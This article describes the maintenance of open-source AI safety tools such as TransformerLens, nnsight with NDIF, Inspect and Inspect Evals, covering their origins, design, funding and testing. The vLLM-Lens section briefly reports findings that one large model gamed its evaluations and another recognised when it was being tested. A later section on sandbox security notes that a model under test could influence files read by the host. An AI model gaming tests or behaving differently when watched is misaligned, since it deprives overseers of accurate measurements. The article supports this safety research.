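# Engineering careers maintaining open-source AI safety research tools

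## What are these tools, and who keeps them running?

Researchers who study the safety of AI systems rely on a small set of software packages. Some let a researcher read or alter the calculations inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The main ones are TransformerLens and nnsight, which works with a shared computing service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Other packages give a model tasks and score the results. The main ones are Inspect and its companion collection of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals. All of these tools are open source, meaning that anyone may read, run and change the code without paying. Engineers keep the software working, some as employees of a government or a university, others under contract, on short grants or as volunteers.

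### Looking inside a model, and testing what it does

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In between, the text passes through a stack of layers, each turning one array of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. No programmer chose them, and nobody can tell at a glance what they stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and an interpretability library is software that gives them access to the activations.

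GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to run on a laptop, so tutorials often start with it. The quick-start guide for nnsight uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which GPT-2 splits into ten tokens and completes with "Paris". One line of code reads the output of the seventh layer, which is 768 numbers for each token. Another line replaces the output of the first layer with zeros, and the model computes the remaining layers from those zeros. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so this change erases all the information about the prompt. It is a crude intervention, useful mainly for showing how interventions work.

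Real experiments usually make smaller changes. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set just three activations to a fixed value in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Given the words "The truth is the", the altered model produced "lie" rather than "truth". Experimenters cannot get this kind of evidence about what particular activations do just by reading a model's ordinary answers. Hooks are the points in a computation where a user's code can read or replace an activation, and much of an interpretability library consists of putting them in the right places and giving them sensible names.

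Evaluation examines a model's behaviour rather than its internals. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has a dataset of tasks, a solver that gets the model's answers, and a scorer that grades them. One example is a capture-the-flag exercise, a computer-security training format in which the player has to find a hidden string of text. Inspect starts a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. It copies the challenge files into the sandbox and gives the model a command line and a Python interpreter. The model proposes a command, and Inspect runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the exchange reaches 30 messages. The model gets three attempts. The scorer then checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden string. Inspect saves the whole transcript, so a researcher can see how the model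 reached its answer or whether a broken tool stopped it.

The idea is fairly simple. The engineering work is in making it run the same way for models from more than 20 providers, across hundreds of tasks at once, while keeping each model's code inside its sandbox.

### Where the tools came from

TransformerLens, the oldest of the group, dates from 2022. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to try independent research. He says on the project page that he was frustrated because good free software existed for using and training models, but very little for studying how they work inside. He took much of the interface from Garcon, a tool for examining models that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built for internal use at Anthropic. The library now loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families (an architecture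 is a model's internal design). Software engineers Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it, and Larson has been the primary maintainer since February 2026.

SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, is a companion library for sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break activations into more readable pieces. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse and experiment with such findings without writing code. Its team released the site's code in March 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

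Nanda built for people with small models and little hardware. The Northeastern University team behind nnsight and NDIF started with the opposite problem, that the most interesting open models had become too big for most academics to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those written since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, even though better open models were available by then. They attributed this partly to the engineering difficulty of running large models. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, so it has to be spread across many chips on several machines.

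Their answer was to separate the experiment from the hardware. A researcher writes the experiment in nnsight on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which keeps large models loaded and runs experiments from many users on the same copy. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to launch the service, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. A supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois supplies the computing power. Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric* listing dates the server code to July 2023. The Northeastern group develops both nnsight and NDIF, and the latest nnsight release, 0.8.4, came out on 23 November 2026.

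Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. J.J. Allaire, the founder of the data-science software company RStudio, created Inspect there during a sabbatical, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). He wanted to make large evaluations reproducible. AISI opened the code to the public in May 2024 and still runs many of its own evaluations on it, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Husain lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the other users. AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Anthropic describes as an AI evaluation nonprofit.

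A framework is of limited use without tests to run in it. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire wrote that organisations had been implementing the same published benchmarks separately and privately, so they duplicated work and nobody reviewed anyone else's version. Inspect Evals pools those implementations. AISI set it up in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The collection held more than 70 evaluations by July 2025.

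The similar names regularly cause confusion. AISI helped launch both projects, but separate teams now run them. The maintainer of Inspect Evals changed recently. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), so older descriptions that name Arcadia Impact as the maintainer are out of date.

### What maintaining free software means

An open-source licence sets the legal terms on which other people may use a project's code. Inspect uses the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive. Anyone may use, copy, alter or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The developers don't guarantee that it works, so nobody is obliged to fix a fault that a user finds.

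Suppose a researcher notices that TransformerLens computes slightly different numbers for a model than the model's original code does. Meyer identified this kind of mismatch in *TransformerLens 2.0* as one of the two main problems with adding models to the library. The researcher describes the fault in an issue, a public report on GitHub, where all these projects keep their code. Someone, possibly the same researcher, writes a correction and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, reads the change, runs the automated tests, and accepts it, declines it or asks for revisions. If the maintainer accepts it, whoever wrote it becomes a contributor. Accepted changes accumulate until the maintainer publishes a release, a numbered version that users can install with one command.

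Meyer adopted a version-numbering convention that is meant to show users when an update might break their code. The last number goes up for a repair, the middle one for an addition, and the first one when something is removed from the library. Following the convention takes discipline, because a maintainer who wants to rename something has to keep the old name working until the next major version.

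Accepting a correction creates lasting work for the maintainer, who has to understand it for as long as it stays in the code, even if the contributor never comes back. In Meyer's first month as a part-time maintainer, the project merged around 30 pull requests from about 20 people. Many of the requests had waited a long time for a reply, and the issue list was still full at the end of the month. Inspect Evals now takes pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other users who find a fault can open an issue and upload logs that show it. The project is still open source, because the right to use and copy code does not include a right to have one's changes accepted.

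### Why it costs labour every month

These tools need ongoing maintenance partly because they depend on other programs that keep changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) package listing lists 41 other packages that Inspect needs to run, each with its own developers and timetable. It also rules out four versions of one of them, click, which handles typed commands. An exclusion like that normally means that somebody hit a failure, traced it to the dependency and added the exception.

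These tools also depend on one another and on outside libraries. Inspect Evals needs a recent version of Inspect. TransformerLens gets its models from Transformers, a library run by the company Hugging Face. Tens of thousands of other open-source projects also build on Transformers, but Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* describes its maintainers as a small team. When Transformers changes, people whose projects depend on it have to check what broke.

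New models also create maintenance work. Until 2026, every new architecture had to be written into TransformerLens by hand. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called this the project's biggest single pain point because support lagged behind the field while requests for particular models accumulated. NDIF needs further upkeep because it is a running service. If its shared server goes down, everyone's experiments stop at once, whereas a library neglected for a month still works on the machines where it worked before.

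AISI published at least one version of Inspect every month from April 2024 to September 2026, including 17 in May 2026 and ten that September. These counts give a rough idea of the pace of work, but they don't show how many hours it took, and much of it was surely on new features rather than upkeep. Someone still had to prepare, test and publish each version.

Sharing a tool reduces the total amount of this work and leaves the rest to fewer people. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own internal framework with Inspect despite the drawbacks. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists several, including slower arrival of new features and the risk that outside maintainers would not prioritise Apollo's needs. For published tests, the alternative is worse if Arcadia Impact is right that users without Inspect Evals would fall back on unmaintained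 research code scattered across individual projects. Arcadia Impact made that argument while asking for money, but Allaire's account of duplicated work is consistent with it.

### Who employs the people who do it

More than one kind of institution does this work. AISI employs engineers directly and has also contracted out maintenance. When Arcadia Impact still ran Inspect Evals, Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, said that AISI had contracted Arcadia Impact to maintain it and that the developers were remote contractors. Jay was working from Australia.

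Others work without an employer. One developer used Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, to raise money for a month of full-time work on Inspect and then to seek more for the following month. Meridian Labs based two of its packages on that developer's code. Volunteers have also done a good deal. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which five to ten engineers rebuilt published tests for Inspect Evals under one project manager.

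| Kind of body | Example | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Develops Inspect, with Meridian Labs |
| University | Northeastern University | Develops nnsight and runs NDIF |
| Nonprofit | Generality Labs | Maintains Inspect Evals |
| Contractor | Arcadia Impact, by Jay's account | Formerly maintained Inspect Evals for AISI |
| Individual grantee | Developer with Manifund donations | Wrote features for Inspect |
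| Volunteer | Cohorts that Abbas and colleagues organised | Added tests to Inspect Evals |

The Manifund grantee and the cohort volunteers were contributors, so someone else decided whether to accept their code. Even the volunteer programme needed paid staff. The project manager reviewed each plan before coding started and each draft afterwards, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the coordination.

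## What does maintaining an interpretability library involve?

Much of the work is keeping up with new models, because each may arrange or name its internal parts differently from the last. Researchers want to study a new model soon after it appears, so someone has to make its activations accessible to the code they already have. On 29 October 2026, Hugging Face added Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, to its Transformers library. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists that release as version 5.22.0, although version 5.0 had come out only in January.

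TransformerLens translates every model's component names into one shared set, which is convenient for users but takes maintainers a lot of work. With nnsight, users work with each model's existing names. Its maintainers put more of their effort into the systems that run experiments, including NDIF's shared servers.

### How model designs differ

Most language models are transformers with broadly similar parts. For each token, the model keeps a running array of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The better one token's query matches a second token's key, the more of the second token's value attention copies to the first. The MLP then processes each token separately.

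An interpretability library's code has to handle differences between models that a researcher who wants the attention output of the seventh layer may not care about. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in one combined step, whereas Meta's Llama models use three separate steps. GPT-2 represents word order by adding a learned array for each position, while Llama rotates the queries and keys. Llama's MLP also has an extra component called a gate.

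### Rebuilding every model by hand

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens had its own general-purpose transformer, called HookedTransformer, with the hooks already in place. To support a new architecture, a contributor rewrote its calculations in the common form and wrote code to convert the published weights, the numbers that training produces, into the library's layout. This design let researchers write an analysis once and run it on every supported model.

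A rewritten model could differ slightly from the original without anyone noticing. According to TransformerLens' *Releases* page, version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to their behaviour in Transformers and fixed a fault that made the Bloom family produce odd text when the library reused stored results from earlier tokens. Version 2.15.1 corrected how the library handled word order in Llama. Anyone who ran experiments on the affected models before these fixes may have studied a slightly different model from the one they named in their paper.

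Converting weights into a standard format also took time on every load. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and nnsight took 6.0 seconds. They thought this conversion was the likely cause of the difference.

In 2024 Meyer listed some ideas for fixing the underlying problem: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that outsiders could publish, and a more modular version of the existing system. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the solution. But the redesign, partly funded by a grant through Manifund, is a wrapper that also accepts plugins.

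### Wrapping the original model

Version 3.0, which Larson released in April 2026 after more than a year of design and development, leaves the Hugging Face model as it is. A new class called TransformerBridge puts hooks around the model's existing parts. For each architecture it needs an adapter, a short piece of code that lists which part of the original corresponds to which standard name. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives the mappings for Llama-style models and for GPT-2, and the main entries look like this:

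| Standard name | In a Llama-style model | In GPT-2 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` | Turns tokens into arrays of numbers |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` | The stack of layers |
| `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` | Attention |
| `q`, `k`, `v` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `c_attn`, for all three | Queries, keys and values |
| `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` | Processes each token separately |
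| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` | Scores each possible next token |

A researcher who loads a Llama model can get the queries in the first layer by asking for `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`. When the library loads the model, it reads the architecture's name from the configuration file and picks the matching adapter, which maps `blocks` to `model.layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `q` to `q_proj`. The hook therefore sits on the output of `q_proj` in the first layer, and the researcher doesn't need to know that name.

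GPT-2 is harder because its `c_attn` step produces queries, keys and values together. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes a component that separates them and makes the queries available at `blocks.0.attn.qkv.q_hook_out`. The names are therefore close to uniform, though the `qkv` in this one still reflects the combined step.

An adapter also contains rules for rearranging weights. Each layer runs several copies of the attention step in parallel, called heads. A Llama-style model stores the query weights for all its heads in one matrix with *n* × *h* rows and *m* columns, where *n* is the number of heads, *h* is the size of one head's query and *m* is the width of the residual stream. TransformerLens users expect a separate *m* × *h* matrix for each head, so the rule splits the large matrix into *n* pieces and transposes each one. Some models have fewer key and value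 heads than query heads. If the adapter doesn't pass on the number of key and value heads, the code reshapes the keys as if every query head had its own, and the checks fail with an obscure error.

TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide describes adapter work as mostly bookkeeping, which seems fair for a model that resembles an existing one. The library's *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* still asks the developer to read all the setup and calculation code for the new model, take notes, and start from the nearest existing adapter. According to the guide, the biggest waste of time is writing code before understanding the architecture. The mistakes it warns about are small, such as using the wrong name for a component. The last normalisation step is `model.norm` in one model and `model.final_layernorm` in another, and a constant that appears in every normalisation step has at least three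 names across models that otherwise look identical.

Maintainers also have to keep the instructions up to date. An adapter's author has to register it in several files, but the specification lists two, the creation guide three and the contributing guide four. An automated test catches mismatches between the main lists.

Some new model designs don't fit the existing components. One keeps a stack of several residual streams in each layer instead of a single stream. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* reference describes the special component this required, which exposes the whole stack and separately presents the active stream in the ordinary shape so that existing analysis code can read and change it. Developers outside the project can take on some of this work by shipping an adapter in their own package, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture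 Adapter Registration* describes.

### Checking that the numbers agree

Wrapping the original model avoids many errors, but some adapters still recalculate part of a layer to expose its intermediate values. The recalculation can go wrong if it does two steps in the wrong order or rounds at a different point from the original. So for every new adapter, a program runs both the Hugging Face model and the wrapped version and compares their activations.

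The program scores the adapter in phases. The first checks that the wrapped model's outputs match the original's, and requires a score of 100%. The second and third cover the hooks, the gradients (which measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output) and the optional weight processing. Both phases require 75%, and the adapter must also pass two tests in each: the model's scores for possible next tokens must match, and so must its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a given text. The fourth phase rates the quality of generated text, and a low score only adds a note to the record.

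A low test score takes time to investigate even when the adapter works correctly. The adapter for M2M100, a translation model from Meta, scored 100% in the first two phases and 38.6 in the fourth. The developer found that the adapter produced exactly the same tokens as the original model. M2M100 requires a target language, and the test hadn't specified one.

Small numerical differences are the hardest to judge, since rounding alone causes some. As an easy test, TransformerLens recommends rerunning both versions with 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits, instead of the usual 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven. If the difference shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, rounding caused it, and if it stays the same size, there is a bug.

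Harmless rounding can have visible effects in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny discrepancy may change which sub-network is chosen, and the results then diverge. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that when Mixtral, a model of this kind, ran in 16-bit numbers, the errors in its next-token scores had a standard deviation of around 0.002 relative to the original. A single tolerance for every model would reject good adapters if it were strict and miss real faults if it were loose.

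These checks also need hardware. Each run loads a full model, and a single graphics processor usually can't hold two at once, so developers run the checks one at a time. The creation guide suggests testing up to five small versions of each model, preferably with no more than seven billion parameters. This is sensible, but it can leave the largest versions untested, and those may be the ones researchers most want to study.

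### What the redesign gained, and what it cost

TransformerLens covered roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out in 2024. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures, including some that process images, and also covered Mamba, which doesn't use attention. Larson described the support for Mamba and hybrid designs as a rough proof of concept. The headline figure of 9,000 models counts every model that an adapter should be able to load, and the project separately records which ones have passed the full checks.

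The change most likely to catch researchers out concerns weight processing. The old loader rewrote the weights by default to make them easier to analyse. One of these rewrites, called folding, removes the adjustable part of a normalisation step. Suppose *x* is the normalised input. The model multiplies it by a learned scale *γ*, adds a learned shift *β*, and passes the result to a layer with weights *W* and bias *b*:

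*W*(*γx* + *β*) + *b* = (*Wγ*)*x* + (*Wβ* + *b*)

The right-hand side gives the same answer, so the old loader stored *Wγ* as the new weights and *Wβ* + *b* as the new bias, and dropped *γ* and *β*. This changes some of the numbers inside the model but not its predictions.

TransformerBridge leaves the original weights unprocessed unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. A researcher who moves an old notebook to the new loader and forgets to switch the mode on may see different activations with no error message. Some methods depend on the processed weights, including one for measuring how much each part of a model contributes to a particular prediction. The new default is probably still better, because the activations a researcher reads are now the ones the published model computes.

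Other changes are more visible. The point formerly named `hook_resid_pre` is now `hook_in`. Short model names such as `gpt2` still work but produce a warning, and the project plans to remove them in the next major version. At launch, the project also dropped four loading options, including the one that split a model across several graphics processors.

The old names keep working through a layer of aliases. Larson wrote that aliases have "a real maintenance cost" and that version 4.0 might remove them. HookedTransformer also stays in place throughout version 3, so the project has two systems that do much the same job. The TransformerLens maintainers ask contributors who change a feature in one to change it in the other in the same pull request, because differences between the two have regularly caused bugs. They have also switched off the end-to-end tests for HookedTransformer because the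 tests were interfering with one another in the automated test system. Reviewers now need to take extra care with changes to the old code, which many existing notebooks still rely on.

The new method also ties TransformerLens more closely to Transformers. An adapter refers to parts by their names in Hugging Face's code, so a renamed part can break it. Transformers had its first major release in five years shortly before TransformerLens 3.0. The release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, list significant changes to how it loads weights and splits text into tokens. Larson hopes to eventually automate writing adapters and has started building a tool that drafts them with Claude.

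### How nnsight runs an experiment

The maintainers of nnsight don't have to write adapters, because it works with any network built in PyTorch, the programming library underneath most of these models. It exposes each part of a network under its original name, but this means users have to know that the layers are in `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama.

The original design rests on what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, a record of the experiment that is separate from the model. One of their examples gives Llama 3.1 8B two prompts, one about the city where the Louvre is and one about the city where the Colosseum is. The experiment copies an activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt at the sixth layer. The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" when it would otherwise have said "Paris". nnsight handles this in several steps:

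1. It builds an outline of the model that has the shape of every part but no weights, so this step takes little memory even for a very large model.
2. The researcher opens a block of code and refers to the output of the sixth layer. That output doesn't exist yet, so nnsight returns a placeholder, which the paper calls a proxy.
3. Each operation on a placeholder adds a node to the graph and returns another placeholder. Here the nodes select the array for the last token of "Colosseum", write it over the array for the last token of "Louvre", and save the final output.
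4. When the block ends, nnsight attaches hooks to the parts of the model that the graph mentions, and to no others.
5. The model runs. When it reaches the sixth layer, the hook passes the real output to the graph, which carries out the copy and hands the changed output back. The remaining layers then work from the changed version.
6. nnsight deletes each intermediate value once nothing else needs it, keeps whatever the researcher asked to save, and removes the hooks.

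The paper also defines this formally. The model is a graph *C* with values *V* and operations *A*, and the experiment is a second graph *C′* with values *V′* and operations *A′*. Two kinds of link join the graphs. A getter feeds a value of the model into an operation of the experiment, so it belongs to *V* × *A′*. A setter feeds a value of the experiment into an operation of the model, so it belongs to *V′* × *A*. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can use the sixth layer's output to change the tenth layer, but can't use the tenth layer's output to change the sixth in the same run.

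Because the graph is data, nnsight can save it as a text file or send it to another computer. But the maintainers had to reproduce much of PyTorch to make this work. Placeholders have to behave like real arrays in ordinary code, so the maintainers wrapped all 217 of PyTorch's basic array operations.

nnsight's developers have since changed the design so that the researcher's code runs as normal PyTorch code in a separate thread. The thread pauses whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet, then receives the real array. Users still have to ask for layers in the order the model runs them, and they get this wrong often enough that the January 2026 release added a warning and a troubleshooting table to the documentation. The new design replaced the central idea of the published paper, but most users could ignore the change because the basic form of an experiment stayed much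 the same.

### Running NDIF as a shared service

NDIF runs its models on the Delta cluster in Illinois and its web front end on the New England Research Cloud, so a fault may originate at either site or in the Northeastern team's own code.

As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe NDIF, a request arrives at a web server, which queues it. A second program sends it to the machines that hold the requested model. If the model is too big for one processor, each processor holds a slice, and all of them must receive the whole experiment before any can start. When the experiment accesses an activation split across processors, NDIF gathers the pieces, applies any change and redistributes them. NDIF then stores the results, the server notifies the researcher's computer, and nnsight downloads them.

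Keeping the models loaded saves users time. Loading Llama 3.1 70B took 43.6 seconds on the group's own hardware, while setup through NDIF took 0.7 seconds. The experiment ran slightly slower remotely, at 2.4 seconds compared with 2.0, because of communication overhead. With small models, this overhead outweighs the time saved on loading.

**Scheduling and load.** In the version tested in the paper, requests for the same model ran one after another. The team simulated 1 to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B on a single graphics processor, each requesting the output of one random layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. These requests were very light, and one person training a small network on the model's activations could delay everyone else for much longer. Preventing such delays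 is the usual reason for quotas on shared machines. NDIF's *The Fabric* sets out who may use the service but doesn't specify how much each person may use. The team planned to combine several users' requests into one run of the model, which would shorten the queue, but the server would have to keep their data separate.

Educational and research users need an affiliation with a US institution, or a US collaborator, to use the publicly funded machines. They sign in through CILogin, a service that lets people use their university accounts elsewhere, and nnsight then identifies them by a key. Some companies also require permission before anyone downloads their models. NDIF avoided building a separate system to check for that permission, because preparing a request involves fetching the model's outline from Hugging Face, which refuses anyone who lacks it.

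**Security.** Users can safely share one copy of a model only if none of them can damage it for the others. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run any code, so each of them needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's designers relied on the intervention graph to make sharing safe. It applied each change only for the length of a run, and users worked only with a copy of the model's weights. A server that runs users' own Python code would need another way to confine that code, so the newer design of nnsight may well have made this part of the job harder.

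Much of the work is routine. NNsight's January release, version 0.5.14, contained 59 sets of changes across 37 files (NNsight, 2026). Researchers who send an experiment to NDIF can now see whether it is waiting, running or finished, and how long each stage has taken. The release also fixed a status check that failed whenever the server left one field empty. It changed how users enter the server's address, so anyone who had set the old option had to edit their configuration.

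### The vLLM-Lens benchmark

In 2026 AISI released a competing tool, vLLM-Lens. It builds on vLLM, a free program that many organisations use to run language models quickly. AISI's developers wanted to study very large models. Read and colleagues (2026) had found signs that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, recognised when it was being tested, but they hadn't found the same in smaller models. The developers found that other tools either couldn't run such large models or ran them too slowly.

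vLLM gets much of its speed from processing many requests together, in a mix that changes from moment to moment. vLLM-Lens therefore has to track which rows of numbers belong to which request, so that it records or changes only the right ones. The vllm-lens package page, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, shows a user adding a chosen array to the activations at a particular layer and position while the model generates text through Inspect.

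The developers compared the tools by using OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, to generate 1,000 responses to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Each tool had to record the residual stream at one layer for every token. The developers used default settings and tried to follow each tool's documentation. For tools that don't choose their own batch size, they started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fitted in memory.

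vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the version of nnsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording at all. In a separate test on several machines, it ran three lie detectors, each a small classifier that works on activations, over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes.

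The developers tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster they used for the comparison, which they noted may have favoured it. They didn't test nnsight's remote execution. They also thought the figures might understate vLLM-Lens's advantage in realistic audits, where researchers apply different operations to different conversations at once. vLLM-Lens does much less than the other two, since it gives access only to the residual stream, and the developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need more.

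Two years earlier, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had timed nnsight and TransformerLens on Llama 3.1 8B, and both took about a third of a second. They concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its features. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the 2024 test measured one pass over 32 short prompts, while AISI's measured the generation of 1,000 full responses, where vLLM's batching helps most. The older libraries hadn't necessarily become slower. Researchers had started to want long transcripts from very large models, and a tool that nobody had adapted to that work could fall behind by a factor of ten or more even without new bugs.

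The gap with nnsight may also have closed quickly. AISI tested version 0.6.3, and its developers thought most of the difference came from problems that a pending pull request addressed. When they tried that code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. By late November nnsight had reached version 0.8.4, so the factor of 10.6 comes from a version that its maintainers have since replaced several times. TransformerLens would be harder to speed up this way, because version 3.0 wraps the Transformers version of each model, and plain Transformers was eight times slower than vLLM-Lens in the test.

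vLLM-Lens has upkeep of its own ahead of it, because it depends on internal parts of vLLM that its developers describe as poorly documented. It also has a newer rival. Neuronpedia released a fast interpretability engine on 31 August 2026, and Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, explains that the team built it from scratch to run its own website.

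## What does maintaining an evaluation framework involve?

The Inspect team spends much of its time keeping up with changes in outside software and services, while the Inspect Evals team maintains the tests. Many of these tests began as a research group's own code, and someone has to check that the rebuilt version still measures what the original did.

### One task from start to score

scBench is a published benchmark that tests whether models can analyse data on gene activity in single cells. Inspect Evals includes 30 of its 394 tasks, the ones that are public. A typical task gives the model a data file and asks it to filter out low-quality cells or report some biological quantity. As Inspect Evals' *scBench* page describes the set-up, a task goes through these steps:

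1. Inspect loads the dataset. Each of the 30 samples has written instructions, a reference to a data file and settings for grading the answer.
2. Inspect starts a sandbox for the sample. Here it is a Docker container (a lightweight isolated system) with four processors, 16 GB of memory and the usual scientific Python packages. A set-up step downloads the data file into it.
3. The solver takes over. By default this is mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives the model its instructions, picks out the commands in the model's reply, runs them and returns whatever they printed.
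4. The model works through the data this way. The command line is its only tool. When it has an answer, it writes it to a file named `eval_answer.json`.
5. The scorer reads that file and compares it with the reference answer. For a numerical question, it checks whether the number is within a set tolerance. If the file is missing, the model scores zero, even if it gave the right answer in its messages.
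6. Inspect saves the messages, commands, outputs and score in a log, then calculates the model's accuracy over all the samples.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, since nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. However, mini-SWE-agent is a separate program that runs inside the sandbox and needs to reach the model, so Inspect passes the agent's requests to the model provider and brings back the replies. The maintainers call this connection a bridge, and it needs frequent repairs.

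### Keeping the framework working

The maintainers released eleven versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists well over a hundred changes across these versions. Some of the changes add support for new models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Others repair faults caused by someone else's update. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Python package, which programs use to call Claude, made Inspect's connection to Claude fail. Version 3.31 of OpenAI's package broke the streaming of replies to agents inside a sandbox. Perplexity moved its Sonar models to a different interface, and requests to them failed until the maintainers adapted Inspect. These breakages are a nuisance, but users notice them straight away.

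Maintainers also have to handle interruptions in large runs, since a model provider may refuse requests or a connection may drop after hours of work. Husain describes Inspect's eval sets, which retry failed tasks and reuse the samples that had already finished. Several of the October changes fix problems with this recovery process, including one where a resumed run used the sandbox named in the old log instead of the task's own.

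Security work has grown as models have become more capable. A model being tested controls the contents of its sandbox, so even reading a file from there carries some risk. Until mid-October, Inspect read files from a Docker sandbox by unpacking an archive on the host machine, and the model could influence the archive's contents. The maintainers stopped this, and two weeks later restricted file reads to the permissions of the sandbox's ordinary user. Users whose code relied on the wider permissions now have to request them explicitly, and some extension packages also need changes.

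The maintainers sometimes get a design wrong at first. On 6 October they moved Inspect's core data types into a new package, and they removed that package eight days later.

### Turning research code into a maintained test

Amanfu (2026) describes moving scBench into Inspect Evals. The original code fetched its data from one company's servers and ran the model's commands directly on the researcher's machine. Amanfu put the data on Hugging Face, built a container and rewrote the scoring code for five kinds of answer.

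Most of the scoring code was routine, but small conventions mattered. A model may write 6420 as text instead of as a number, or the gene PTPRC as ptprc. The new scorer has to treat each case as the old one does, or the same answer will get different scores. Amanfu wrote tests for each scorer, plus one that compares the prompts, tools and resource limits with those of the original.

Comparing the results revealed bigger problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 50% of the 30 tasks in the original set-up and 30% in Inspect. Amanfu attributed the gap largely to the simple agent used in place of mini-SWE-agent. This substitute had separate tools for shell commands and Python, and each Python call started afresh, so data loaded into a variable in one call was gone in the next. The message limit also worked differently and roughly halved the number of turns a model could take. The first Inspect prompt,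 however, helped the models by telling them that they were doing bioinformatics and listing useful libraries.

The scores moved closer together once the port ran the real mini-SWE-agent. With only 30 tasks, chance may also explain part of a 20-point gap. The documentation still lists Sonnet's score as 30%, so a reader who takes it as a measure of the model's biology skills would probably underestimate them.

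Some differences remain even with the original agent. Inspect cuts off a command's output after 16 kilobytes by default, while the original allowed about a megabyte, so a model that prints a large table may receive only part of it. Inspect Evals publishes a table of these differences, which helps when comparing scores from the two versions.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to add automated tests for their changes and to run the evaluation from start to finish on a few samples. The automated tests use a fake model that returns fixed replies, which makes them cheap and repeatable. An AI system reviews the change first, followed by a maintainer. The guide says that reviewers can't find every problem, so the person who submitted the code remains responsible for fixing faults.

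These rules now apply to repairs, because the project no longer accepts code for new evaluations. Developers of new evaluations keep the code themselves and list the evaluations in a register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these outside evaluations as fairly minimal, so a listing is weaker evidence of quality than inclusion in the collection once was.

Fixing a test can make its new scores incomparable with its old ones. MLE-Bench, for example, gives models machine-learning competitions to solve. According to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, the maintainers dropped one competition on 19 February 2026 because it was no longer available. A week later, they raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. A model tested after that change might score higher than one tested before it just because it had longer to work.

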